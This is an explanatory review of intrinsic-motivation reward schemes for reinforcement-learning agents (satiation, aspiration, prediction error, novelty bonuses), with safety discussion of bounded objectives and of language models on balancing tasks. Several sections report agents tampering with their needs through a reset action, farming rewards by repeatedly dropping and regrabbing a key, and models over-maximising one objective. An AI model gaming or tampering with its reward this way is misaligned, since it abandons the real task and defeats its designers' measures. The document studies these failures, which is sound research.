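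Growing needs can reduce that advantage, so Metoyer checked it after the experiments. He found the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each environment and replayed it with the full satiation reward. At every growth rate used in training, at least one successful path earned more than the 0.75 cap on every layout. The margin was smallest at the fastest rate in DoorKey, where the shortest path earned no more than the cap on 35 layouts. On those layouts, the agent had to drop the key and pick it up again once to exceed the cap.

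When the reset action was available, the best successful path that Metoyer checked used it once or twice and then solved the task, for a return of at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7. In a smaller grid where he could calculate the best policy exactly, the reset action raised the best possible return by only 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. Yet PPO lost a reward of nearly 1 when the action was available.

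The agents also did not become skilled at tampering. Their choices stayed close to random, and at the slower growth rate they used the reset action less often than an agent choosing randomly among its seven actions. Depending on the setting, between 73% and 92% of episodes included picking up the key, but the agents got the door open in just 14% to 17%, and the average episode ran nearly to the time limit. Their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward.

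Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random resets its needs about once every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, each need reaches only about 0.04 in that time, and the total drive about 0.006. A random policy therefore earns nearly the maximum satiation reward from the start, and the agent can learn only the timing of resets from it. The frequent small changes in drive may also mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

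The training logs fit this account. Half of the DoorKey agents reached the goal by chance within about 27,000 of their two million steps, and only 1 of 80 never did. But of the 77 that had reached it and later failed, only 7 had ever partly learned to reach it, so most of these failures were not cases of forgetting. The experiments can't isolate the effect of normalisation, because without it the agents also failed when trained on task reward alone.

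### Putting a price on tampering

Metoyer also charged the agent for each use of the reset action, in DoorKey with the slower growth rate and normalisation on.

| Price per use | Seeds solved | Median share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

The jump between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that 3 of 20 seeds would solve the task at 0.1. He had calculated that the ideal agent in the smaller grid would stop tampering at a penalty of about 0.011, and had expected PPO to continue past that point. A rough calculation suggests why it did not. With γ = 0.99, an agent that resets its needs on one step in seven incurs discounted penalties equivalent to about 14 immediate ones. At 0.01 per reset these total 0.14, which leaves most of the 0.75, but at 0.1 they total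 1.4 and acting at random produces a net loss.

A penalty can only work if the designer knows which action to penalize. It also slowed learning. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent's success rate averaged 60% over training, compared with 90% when it had no reset action.

### Farming a need

Without a reset action, some agents farmed the satiation reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer counted an agent as farming if it repeated rewarded events more than five times per episode and did not solve the task. In DoorKey with normalisation on, farming depended strongly on how fast the needs grew:

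| Need growth per step | Seeds that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

At 1/20, an earlier round with a slightly different definition found farming in 10 of 10 seeds.

Farming was a bad strategy under the agent's own reward. It kept the need to pick things up low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. The agents at the fastest rate had an average discounted return of −0.94, and none of the episodes where they failed the task came close to the 0.75 that the cap allows.

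Metoyer tried to predict farming with a formula based on how much discounted drive an agent saves by dropping and regrabbing the key, but the predictions failed. Lowering γ should have nearly eliminated farming, but 7 of 10 seeds still farmed, and raising the weight of the satiation reward at a slow growth rate produced no farming. He also tested whether agents farmed because they had not yet discovered the goal. Starting them in the goal's room early in training did not reduce farming: 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 before.

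Farming also depended on the set-up. It disappeared in DoorKey when Metoyer turned normalisation off. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly for a time, with a median peak of 28 pickups per episode at the fastest growth rate. Almost all of them later stopped, and every seed solved the task.

The cap does seem to offer some protection. Metoyer gave other agents a fixed bonus for each event, however often they repeated it. With normalisation off, no satiation agent had farmed its reward, but the fixed-bonus agents farmed theirs in all 20 seeds. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and collected 77 in intrinsic reward, roughly a hundred times the satiation cap.

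### Whether needs should grow back

Making the reward available again did not help in these tasks, although this is what makes satiation rewards attractive for open-ended learning. Metoyer compared growing needs with needs that started at 0.5 and never grew, leaving the agent only the initial need to relieve. Agents first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps when needs grew by 1/160 per step, compared with 283,000 when needs did not grow. Agents learned fastest with the slowest growth rate, at 222,000 steps, and the registered prediction that faster growth would speed learning failed on every measure. Metoyer concluded that the benefit came from one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which he had chosen because they lead to the goal.

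The need for new views helped little without those subgoals. Agents with only that need solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds at the slowest growth rate and in none at 1/160. Agents with a simple novelty bonus solved it in 17 of 20.

Both tasks end at a known goal and reset the needs with every episode, so they can't show whether recurring needs help an agent that runs for a long time and has to maintain many skills. The experiments used only PPO, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that rewards the policy for staying random, which matters because the failed agents were nearly random. The reset action was always available, whereas a real agent might have to work to gain access to its reward. The software also missed door events during the first episode in each copy of the environment. This flaw doesn't affect the cap, but nobody has measured how it affected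 learning.

### The case for bounded objectives

These failures are relevant to a broader proposal in AI safety. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that designers should give agents bounded objectives where they can. Biological needs have an ideal range, and too much food, for example, harms the body. An agent with a bounded objective does well only by staying within such a range, so it has little to gain from extreme actions. It also has less to gain from exploiting flaws in how its designers measured success.

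Having several needs adds a second restraint, because drinking doesn't make up for a lack of food. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for objectives with no natural upper limit, such as profit. If an agent divides ten units of effort between two goals and its reward is the sum of the results, putting everything into one goal is as good as an even split. If the reward is the sum of the square roots of the results, an even split earns 4.5, while putting everything into one goal earns 3.2.

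Metoyer's results support the argument's claim about what a reward makes worthwhile, since giving up on the task was never the best policy. But a bounded reward makes agents safer only if they learn to act on it, and Pihlakas's own benchmarks suggest this is difficult. He trained several standard algorithms in small grid worlds. In the simplest, where more food was always better, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) scored about 19.9, the same as a set of hand-written rules. In another, the agent lost points for having either too little food or too much. There the hand-written rules scored 8.2, while DQN scored about −91, roughly the same as an agent acting at random (−90.8). Keeping the layout fixed raised DQN's best score only to −73.

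DQN could evidently find food, so its difficulty was stopping at the right time. PPO's scores are harder to interpret because it was poor at collecting food when layouts changed.

### Language models on balancing tasks

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple text-based balancing tasks that didn't require them to find anything. At each of 100 steps, the model received its current levels and its reward, and replied with how much to consume. Random changes kept pushing the levels away from their targets. The researchers ran each task ten times per model.

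Both models largely kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, they often started well but then consumed far too much of one resource. In one run with GPT-4o mini, the second level was 287 units above its target by step 28. From step 31, the model raised its consumption of that resource five units at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 to more than 300. By the end, the first level was 3 units from its target and the second was 10,978 units above.

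The models had similar trouble when two unlimited objectives had diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its ten units fairly evenly, but by step 11 it was giving everything to the first objective. It ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, although GPT-4o mini still settled on a single objective in at least one run with the hint.

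The models were shown correct rewards and had plenty of room left in their context windows, so running out of memory does not explain the failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to imitate its own recent answers, or that training on a plain sum of objectives may have made it tend to maximise one of them. They tested neither idea. The first fits the run with steadily growing consumption particularly well, because each answer continued the pattern of the earlier ones.

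*BioBlue* gives examples of these failures but no failure rate, and some runs stayed on target to the end, so it is hard to tell how common the failures were. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, argue for reading individual runs, because averages hide when a failure began and which objective the model favoured. Both models tested date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The two models received the reward only as text and did not train on it, so the tests measure how well they follow a bounded objective, not what they would learn from one.

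Even an agent that handled bounded objectives perfectly would have little reason to learn anything new once it could reliably meet its needs. Pihlakas calls this laziness and counts it as an advantage, because an agent that stops when it has done enough causes fewer side effects. But he does not propose giving agents only bounded objectives. One of his benchmarks combines needs for food and water with gold that the agent can collect without limit, which gives it something to pursue once its needs are met. On this benchmark, hand-written rules scored 16.7 and the best trained agent scored −165.

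## Rewards measured against expectations and aspirations

A reward can fade because the agent has met a need, as with satiation, or because the agent has come to expect it. In the second case, the reward is the difference between what the agent receives and a standard, which can be its past experience or a level the designer sets.

### Habituation at the dispenser

Suppose the agent keeps an expectation E of the task reward r at the dispenser, starting at 0. On each use it earns the surprise r − E instead of r, and then moves E a tenth of the way towards r. If r is always 1, the agent earns 1 on the first use, 0.9 on the second, 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35) on the eleventh, and less than 0.01 on the fiftieth.

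Each surprise changes E by a tenth of the surprise's size, so the surprises add up to ten times the overall change in E. Since E can't rise above 1, the agent can never earn more than 10 in total from the dispenser. If the dispenser broke, the agent would earn about −1 on the next use, and continued use would bring the total back towards zero.

Suppose that opening the lock also gives a task reward of 1. The agent's success rate rises by one percentage point per try, and after the first few dozen tries E trails it by nearly ten points. The agent therefore earns an average surprise of nearly 0.1 per try until it masters the lock. By the thirtieth use of the dispenser, it earns less than 0.05 there, so it has a reason to leave for the lock. It earns nothing from the noise screen or the puzzle, because E predicts only task reward and they never give any.

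Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that animals habituate to rewards of every kind. In their clearest case, animals work to switch on a light and respond less and less during a session. Satiation can't explain this decline, because the animals consume nothing. Their response partly recovers after a break. A running average does not reproduce this recovery, because E stays at 1 however long the agent is away. A designer could let E decay between uses, but that would remove the cap of 10, since the agent could keep leaving and returning for a fresh surprise.

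People's moods also seem to follow surprise. In Blain and Rutledge's *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), 75 people repeatedly bet on one of two cars. They could see the prizes, which varied at random, but had to learn each car's chance of winning. Their happiness after a win depended on how surprising the win was rather than the size of the prize.

### Adding an aspiration level

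Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested both kinds of standard in simulated agents. Their reward has three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ).

The first term is the task reward. The second subtracts an expectation from it, namely the agent's current value estimate of the action. The third subtracts an aspiration level ρ, so any reward below ρ counts as a loss. Following the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues, they searched 1,330 combinations of weights and about 20 aspiration levels, and judged every agent by task reward alone.

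The agents were Q-learners in a grid of 7 × 7 cells divided by walls. Food lay in the corner area opposite the start and gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent on it. Two poison cells gave −1, and two sinkholes were hard to leave. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. In the first version, the food stayed in place and the agent lived for 2,500 steps. In the second, the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps and the agent lived for 5,000. The table shows the average task reward over 100 such worlds for the best agent of each type.

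| Reward the agent learned from | Food stays in place | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison with an aspiration level only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The search chose from about 20 times as many settings for comparison agents as for agents with task reward alone. That can't account for a gap of 775 points, since the standard errors of the two averages are only about 22 and 64. The advantage of adding expectation when the food moves is less certain, because it is only 177 points with a standard error of about 80, and the search chose from even more settings for the combined reward.

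A corridor of four cells, with food in the last, shows how comparison helps. With ρ = 0.95, the agent earns −0.95 in an empty cell, so its estimate for that cell falls below zero. Unvisited cells still have a higher estimate of zero, so the agent moves on until it finds the food. There it earns 0.05 per step and stays. With task reward alone, all the estimates remain at zero until the agent reaches the food by chance.

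### Aspirations and optimistic starting values

The same behaviour arises without an aspiration level if the agent starts with high value estimates, a long-established method called optimistic initialisation. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that subtracting a constant ρ from every reward has the same effect as raising all the starting estimates by ρ/(1 − γ). With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the increase is 90, on a scale where staying at the food forever is worth 100. The agent therefore starts out expecting nearly the maximum return everywhere, and its rewards fall short of that expectation until it finds the food.

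Dubey and colleagues report that, in a supplementary test, comparison could not be reduced to optimistic initialisation. But for their agents that use comparison alone, the two are exactly equivalent. Because the aspiration level is fixed, the estimates start at zero and each life is one unbroken run, an agent with plain task reward and starting estimates of 90 would make the same choices given the same random events. The weight w₃ only rescales the estimates. The two methods can differ if the optimistic agent starts from another value, the aspiration level changes, or the reward also includes expectation.

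The equivalence also changes the explanation for the results with moving food. With ρ = 0.95, the estimate for staying at the food settles at 5, compared with 100 for an agent with task reward alone. Once the food has gone, both estimates fall by the same amount per update if the agents keep waiting there, although Dubey and colleagues argue that the lower one falls faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, 52 updates lower the first agent's estimate from 5 to 0 and the second's from 100 to 95. Untried actions have an estimate of zero in both agents, so the first agent soon prefers them, while the second still prefers to stay.

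The agents with task reward alone had no exploration bonus and relied on random moves to find anything new. The gridworld results therefore show that directed exploration works better than random moves, but not that comparison directs it better than other methods. Dubey and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which agents chose repeatedly among ten options with noisy rewards. This test included a standard method, the upper confidence bound, which favours options the agent has seldom tried. It scored 4,876 over 5,000 steps, compared with 4,796 for an aspiration level that rose in stages, 4,649 for a fixed one and 4,384 for task reward alone. The agent with task reward alone also chose at random on one step in ten throughout, which lowered its score by about 470 points, while the comparison agents made no random choices.

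Agents with neural networks may not get the same benefit. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) points out that a network's estimates can start high but may not stay high for actions the agent has never tried. It adds a bonus based on visit counts instead. Sun, Han and colleagues nevertheless found that subtracting a constant improved exploration in several tasks with networks. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses this technique to help an agent explore while learning to tune an optimisation algorithm.

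### Expectation as short-sightedness

The expectation term has a simple equivalent too. If an agent learns from w₂(r − Q(s, a)) alone, its prediction error is

δ = w₂r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − (1 + w₂) · Q(s, a).

Dividing the agent's error by 1 + w₂ gives the error of an ordinary Q-learner with a rescaled reward and a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂), with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + w₂. The best expectation-only agent with moving food had w₂ = 0.9, which lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.52. Such an agent looks only a few steps ahead, and its estimates stay low and change quickly when the food disappears. Dubey and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 throughout, so their results don't show whether lowering it directly would have worked as well.

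This form of habituation does not make the agent leave the food. The reward used for learning falls to about 0.01 per step there, but the agent's estimate for staying settles near 0.99, which is higher than its estimate for any other action. A short-sighted agent still prefers a cell with food to one without, and in the example of the four activities it would remain at the dispenser. A fading reward makes an agent leave only if its estimate for staying falls below its estimate for going somewhere else.

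### Aspirations that are too high or keep rising

A fixed aspiration level doesn't keep an agent engaged either. In a task that never ends, subtracting the aspiration level ρ from every reward lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The aspiration level affects only how the agent searches before it settles on a policy.

The four activities show how much the level matters. Suppose that only the dispenser gives a reward, all estimates start at zero and ρ = 0.9. The agent tries each of the other activities at most once, finds that the dispenser earns 0.1, and stays there. With ρ = 1.5, even the dispenser's reward falls short of the level, so the agent keeps trying everything while its estimates slowly fall to realistic values. With a learning rate of 0.1, it tries the lock, the noise screen and the puzzle about 400 times each before settling at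 the dispenser. That is more than enough to master the lock, but the agent spends twice as many steps on the noise screen and the puzzle together, which teach it almost nothing.

In the experiments by Dubey and colleagues, high aspirations caused the most trouble when rewards were rare. In a 13 × 13 grid where the agent moved to a random place after each meal, comparison alone scored 103, while comparison combined with expectation scored 130. In a simpler version that always returned the agent to the start, one agent using comparison alone learned to take three steps to reach food right beside it. The researchers suggest that its estimates for the starting cells had become so negative that it delayed eating to avoid going back. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life raised the average score from 132 to 145, the same as adding expectation did.

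Comparison did not help when many options were similar. When the best of ten options had an average reward of 1 and the others between 0.87 and 0.97, agents scored 4,786 with a fixed aspiration level and 4,792 with task reward alone. The paper describes the comparison agents as constantly dissatisfied, because the reward they learned from stayed far lower. They still did about as well on the task, and with options this close there was little to gain from exploring.

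A rising aspiration level worked best when the average reward of every option drifted constantly. Raising the level, ρ, by 0.005 per step scored 34,609, compared with 32,220 for task reward alone and 30,880 for a fixed level. The agent judged each option by the level in force when it last tried that option, so an option left alone for 200 steps looked about 1 point better relative to the current one. In effect, the agent got a bonus for whatever it had not done recently. Such a bonus would keep an open-ended agent switching activities, but would send it back to the noise screen as readily as to an unfinished skill.

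### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, applies the idea of beating expectations to the choice of goals. The proposed agent works on two levels. On the lower level, it learns to reach a given goal, which gives a reward of 1. On the upper level, it picks the next goal by its expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it expects along the way:

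U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …].

Each error is the goal's reward plus potential-based shaping, with the agent's value estimates as the potentials, so the intermediate estimates cancel and leave

U = V − V̂.

Here V is the return the agent's policy would really get from the starting state, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it. The derivation requires V̂ to stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the errors add up.

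Suppose a maze has an exit ten steps from the start, and the attempt ends when the agent reaches it. With γ = 0.99, following the shortest route is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. U is 0.9 while the agent's estimate is 0, falls to 0.4 when the estimate reaches 0.5, and is 0 once the agent has fully learned the route's value. An agent that chose goals by V would repeat the maze forever, but one that chooses by U would then have no reason to go back. Gershman calls this quenching a completed goal. An impossible goal such as the puzzle has V = 0, so U is zero, or negative if the agent expected to succeed.

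Quenching affects which goal the agent chooses, but not how it pursues the goal, because shaping leaves the best route to the exit unchanged.

Gershman sets out five criteria for a good way of choosing goals:

- It should lead the agent to cover many goals without cycling among a few.
- It should favour goals the agent can achieve now, and move on promptly after success.
- It should reuse calculations the agent already makes.
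- The agent should not be able to satisfy it through self-deception.
- It should not depend on whether the designer counts something like hunger as part of the environment's state.

Gershman argues that expected prediction error meets all five, and also proposes mixing it with ordinary value:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂.

With α = 0.2, the maze is worth 0.9 before the agent has learned its value and 0.18 afterwards. A learned goal therefore still gives some reward, so once no goal gives a positive error, the agent returns to the goals with the highest value. This eventually happens in a world with a limited set of goals.

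The criterion about self-deception is the hardest to satisfy. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed prediction error as a measure of an agent's happiness. They proved that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world expects an error of zero on average. They also noted that an agent could have positive errors at every step by keeping its estimates impossibly low, although it would then do nothing sensible. Gershman answers that an agent that inflates its errors by learning slowly also loses value. This holds only if the agent needs accurate estimates to reach its goals. If it knows the way through the maze but its estimate is stuck at 0, its mixed score remains 0.9, five times the score with an accurate estimate.

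Forgetting causes the opposite problem. If the agent loses its skill in the maze and V drops to 0.3 while V̂ stays at 0.9, U becomes −0.6. The agent then avoids the goal it most needs to practise.

*Subjective functions* reports no experiments with agents, and Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The paper's evidence comes mainly from people. For instance, lottery winners are not generally happier than others, which psychologists attribute to hedonic adaptation. People also tend to prefer payments that increase over time, even when the total is smaller. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that an artificial agent would keep learning if it chose goals this way.

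### Predicting errors before correcting them

The main practical difficulty is that the agent must know U before it chooses a goal. To know that the maze offers 0.9, it needs a better estimate of V than V̂, but if it had one, it could correct V̂ and remove the error. A beginner has a second problem, because V is the value of the agent's current policy. If the agent can't yet find the exit, V is close to 0, and so is U. The agent would instead have to predict how much it could gain from practice.

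One way around this is to learn about errors separately from values. Gershman names *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Parker and Sheppard, 2025) as the closest existing method. Its agent keeps a second table, Z(s, a), of the latest prediction error for each action in each state. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest value estimate. When it explores, it favours actions with high Z instead of choosing uniformly at random. As the value estimates improve, the errors shrink, and the agent explores elsewhere.

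The method worked well in several small tasks. In one, a nearby exit gave half the reward of a distant one, and each step carried a penalty of 1. On a scale where the distant exit counted as 4 and the nearby one as 2, agents with the error table averaged more than 3.8 by the end of training, while those with ordinary random exploration averaged below zero. In Mountain Car, where an agent must rock a car back and forth to get up a hill, a neural-network version began to improve after 200 attempts. The same network with random exploration learned little or nothing in 400. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, the two methods tied.

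These results show that recent positive errors are a useful guide, at least compared with random exploration. But Z records an error the agent has already made and begun to correct. In the tabular version it starts at zero, so it can't point to a promising action before the agent has tried it. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2025), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, raise a similar objection to exploration bonuses learned from experience, which increase only after the agent has received a larger bonus. Parker and Sheppard also warn that rewards with high variance can trap exploration if the agent follows Z too closely, because a lucky outcome looks the same as a discovery. Their method chooses single actions, not goals, so it doesn't test Gershman's upper level.

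### Reward weights that change across generations

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes simulations in which comparison with expectations changes the reward function. A population of creatures eats, reproduces and dies in a world with no set task. They share one policy, which they keep training with PPO. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven components, including food eaten, offspring produced and coins collected, and all the weights can change except the one on pain.

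Bailey's algorithm, RULE, changes the other weights at each birth. Every creature inherits a set of weights from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares what it has earned with that record. If it has earned more than expected from coins, for example, its offspring inherit a slightly higher weight on coins and a higher expectation, and if it has earned less, they inherit a lower weight and a lower expectation.

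Bailey deliberately made coins rewarding but useless. Each gave a reward of 0.3, and collecting them took time away from eating and reproducing. Every population without learning died out when the supply was constant at 50 or more coins every ten seconds. In the main experiment, Bailey started with 10 coins every ten seconds and steadily increased the supply past 50.

With fixed reward weights, all 80 populations died out, including those that kept learning. Learning delayed the collapse (from about 6,200 to 10,000 seconds on average when the supply grew slowly), but the creatures were still learning to collect coins. With RULE, 8 of 10 populations survived the slower increase and 10 of 12 the faster one. In the survivors, the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04, and the creatures left many coins on the ground.

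On its own, the rule has the opposite effect to habituation, because a reward that exceeds expectations grows. Births and deaths correct this, because creatures that collected many coins had fewer offspring, so fewer of the next generation inherited a high weight on coins. A single agent that never reproduced would keep its original weights, so an open-ended agent running alone would need some other signal that a behaviour was harming it.

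RULE could also strengthen a behaviour. When coins gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight on coins rose to the maximum of 1, even in a population that had never seen them and started with a weight of 0.001. In populations that already collected coins, the weight on food fell at the same time, from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations survived, but a stronger poison killed all 12.

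Letting the creatures' bodies evolve as well made the populations less likely to survive. All 12 died out under the faster increase in coins, and 3 of 12 died out under the slower one. RULE can also adjust only the weights of the seven components that Bailey chose, so a creature that discovered a new kind of activity would earn nothing for it unless it affected one of those components.

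## Rewards for visiting new states

Most of the rewards described so far depend on events that a designer lists in advance, such as eating or opening a door. A novelty reward needs no such list, because the agent earns it for reaching states it has rarely or never visited, whatever they contain. It can therefore lead the agent to activities that nobody foresaw.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward uses a count N(s) of the agent's visits to each state s, and adds a bonus to the task reward:

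bonus = β/√N(s),

where β sets its strength. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the tenth 0.32 and the thousandth 0.03. The square root comes from statistics. As Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, explain, the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least. A bonus of 1/N fades faster, and an agent that relies on it may explore too little to find a near-optimal policy.

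In the example of the four activities, suppose each activity counts as one state, β is 10, and the agent always picks the activity with the highest current reward. The bonus for the hundredth try at the lock is 1, the same as the dispenser's task reward. The dispenser also has a fading bonus, so the agent returns to the lock more and more rarely. By its 10,000th use of the dispenser, the agent has tried the lock about 83 times, which is nearly enough to master it, but it has tried the noise screen and the puzzle just as often. Changing β changes how long the agent practises, but no value of β makes it practise the lock more than the puzzle.

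### Images that never repeat

An agent with a camera receives images rather than a list of four states. A noise screen of only 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns. If the agent counts visits to each exact image, almost every pattern it sees is new and earns the full bonus of 10. The dispenser gives 11 on its first use but only about 8 on its second, and the bonuses for the lock and the puzzle also fall. The agent therefore tries each of them about once and then stays at the noise screen forever.

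Exact counts also fail without noise, because an agent in a large environment rarely sees the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which treat similar images as partly familiar. They use a density model, which estimates how probable each image is given the images so far. Let ρ be the model's probability for an image before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has learned from it once. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ past sightings among n̂ images, then

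ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more sighting of an image raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9. If the probability rises only to 0.101, the pseudo-count is about 90, because the model adjusts less when the image is more familiar.

Pseudo-counts can make even the noise screen familiar. Suppose the model treats the 100 pixels as independent. After a large number n of patterns, learning from one more raises that pattern's probability by a factor of about 1 + 100/n. Its pseudo-count is therefore about n/100, even though the agent has never seen it before. With β = 10, the bonus falls to the dispenser's reward of 1 after about 10,000 patterns. This works only if the model learns more slowly as its experience grows, a condition noted in *Count-Based Exploration with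 Neural Density Models* (2017). Otherwise the pseudo-count stops growing and the bonus never disappears.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games in which random exploration works badly. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in one of them, Montezuma's Revenge. With the bonus, an agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level within 50 million frames. Optimistic starting values, the method equivalent to a fixed aspiration level, clearly helped in only one of the five games.

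### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler way to detect novelty, known as RND. A target neural network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the predictor's error, which is usually larger for observations unlike earlier ones. When an agent is rewarded for failing to predict what happens next, it can keep the error high just by seeking events with random outcomes. RND avoids this problem because the target always gives the same output for the same observation.

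In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with RND scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for PPO with task reward alone and 4,753 for human players. Agents with RND alone, and no task reward, still found more than half the rooms. Their scores rose at first but did not stay high, because they had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it was familiar. In Pitfall, another Atari game, RND did not help the agent score any points.

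Once the agents had collected all the task reward they could reliably get, many began what Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, or stepped on and off disappearing bridges, possibly because such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The agents also struggled with long-term plans. To finish the first level, a player must save two of its four keys for the last two doors, but the bonus for doing so was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for opening nearer doors.

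RND's bonus can also run out too early when different states look alike. Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, tested RND on a chain of 100 steps with noisy observations, where one wrong action ruined the attempt. After 20 million frames, RND agents had got as far as step 46 on average. Agents rewarded for uncertainty about longer-term outcomes reached the end in all ten seeds. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses another weakness, the inconsistency of RND's bonus, by drawing the target's outputs from a probability distribution.

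### Rewarding an even spread of visits

State-entropy rewards measure how evenly the agent's visits are spread. If p(s) is the share of time spent in state s, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

An agent that uses only one of the four activities has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its time equally has the maximum of 2 bits. This maximum does not fall as the agent gains experience, so an agent that maximises entropy will always spend half its time on the noise screen and the puzzle combined.

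When observations are images, the agent has to estimate how spread out its visited states are. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) describes two common ways to do this, either using a density model or measuring the distance from each state to the most similar ones the agent has visited.

High state entropy doesn't guarantee that the agent explores within a single run. Viteri and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which one action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Under every policy with the highest state entropy, the agent instead moves to a random state and stays there. Its visits are spread evenly over the states across many runs, but it never learns the fact in any of them.

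### Why novelty runs out

In a world with finitely many states, the average novelty bonus based on lifetime visit counts approaches zero over time. If there are S states and β = 1, the bonuses over T steps add up to at most 2√(ST), whatever the agent does, so the average per step is at most 2√(S/T). With 100 states, this limit is 0.2 after 10,000 steps and 0.02 after a million.

A bonus that fades suits a designer with a particular task in mind, because one that never fades can bias the final policy, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns. But an open-ended agent loses this incentive once everything looks familiar, even if it still has skills to learn. The closed lock looks the same on each try, so if the agent counts what it sees, the lock loses most of its novelty long before the agent can open it reliably.

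### Losing the way back to a frontier

Exploration can also stall while much of the world is still unexplored. *Go-Explore* (2019) gives the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores part of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze by chance and finds plenty of novelty. By the time it has exhausted the east maze, it has forgotten how to reach the unexplored part of the west. It has also used up the novelty bonuses on that route, so no reward leads it back. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call this detachment in *First return, then explore*.

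One possible remedy is to make the bonus for a state grow with the time since its last visit. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) cites Dyna-Q+, an agent from 1990 that does this. Ecoffet and colleagues object that such an agent can cycle endlessly between two mazes, relearning the path into one while forgetting the path into the other.

Detachment can happen even if the agent doesn't wander off by chance. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent at the entrance to several corridors. The agent earns a reward of 1/N(s) in each state, where N(s) is the number of times it has visited state s. The longest corridor offers the most reward, so the agent explores it first and then moves to the second longest. After it explores that one, the first looks comparatively new again. The agent can alternate between those two for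 a long time and leave the shorter corridors unexplored.

### A reward that changes during learning

A novelty reward also changes while the agent is learning to collect it. Suppose the agent's estimate of a state's bonus starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the bonus it receives on each visit. The first visit earns a bonus of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.1, but the second visit earns 0.71. After the eleventh visit, the estimate is higher than the next bonus. The agent therefore undervalues the state when its bonus is largest and later comes to overvalue it.

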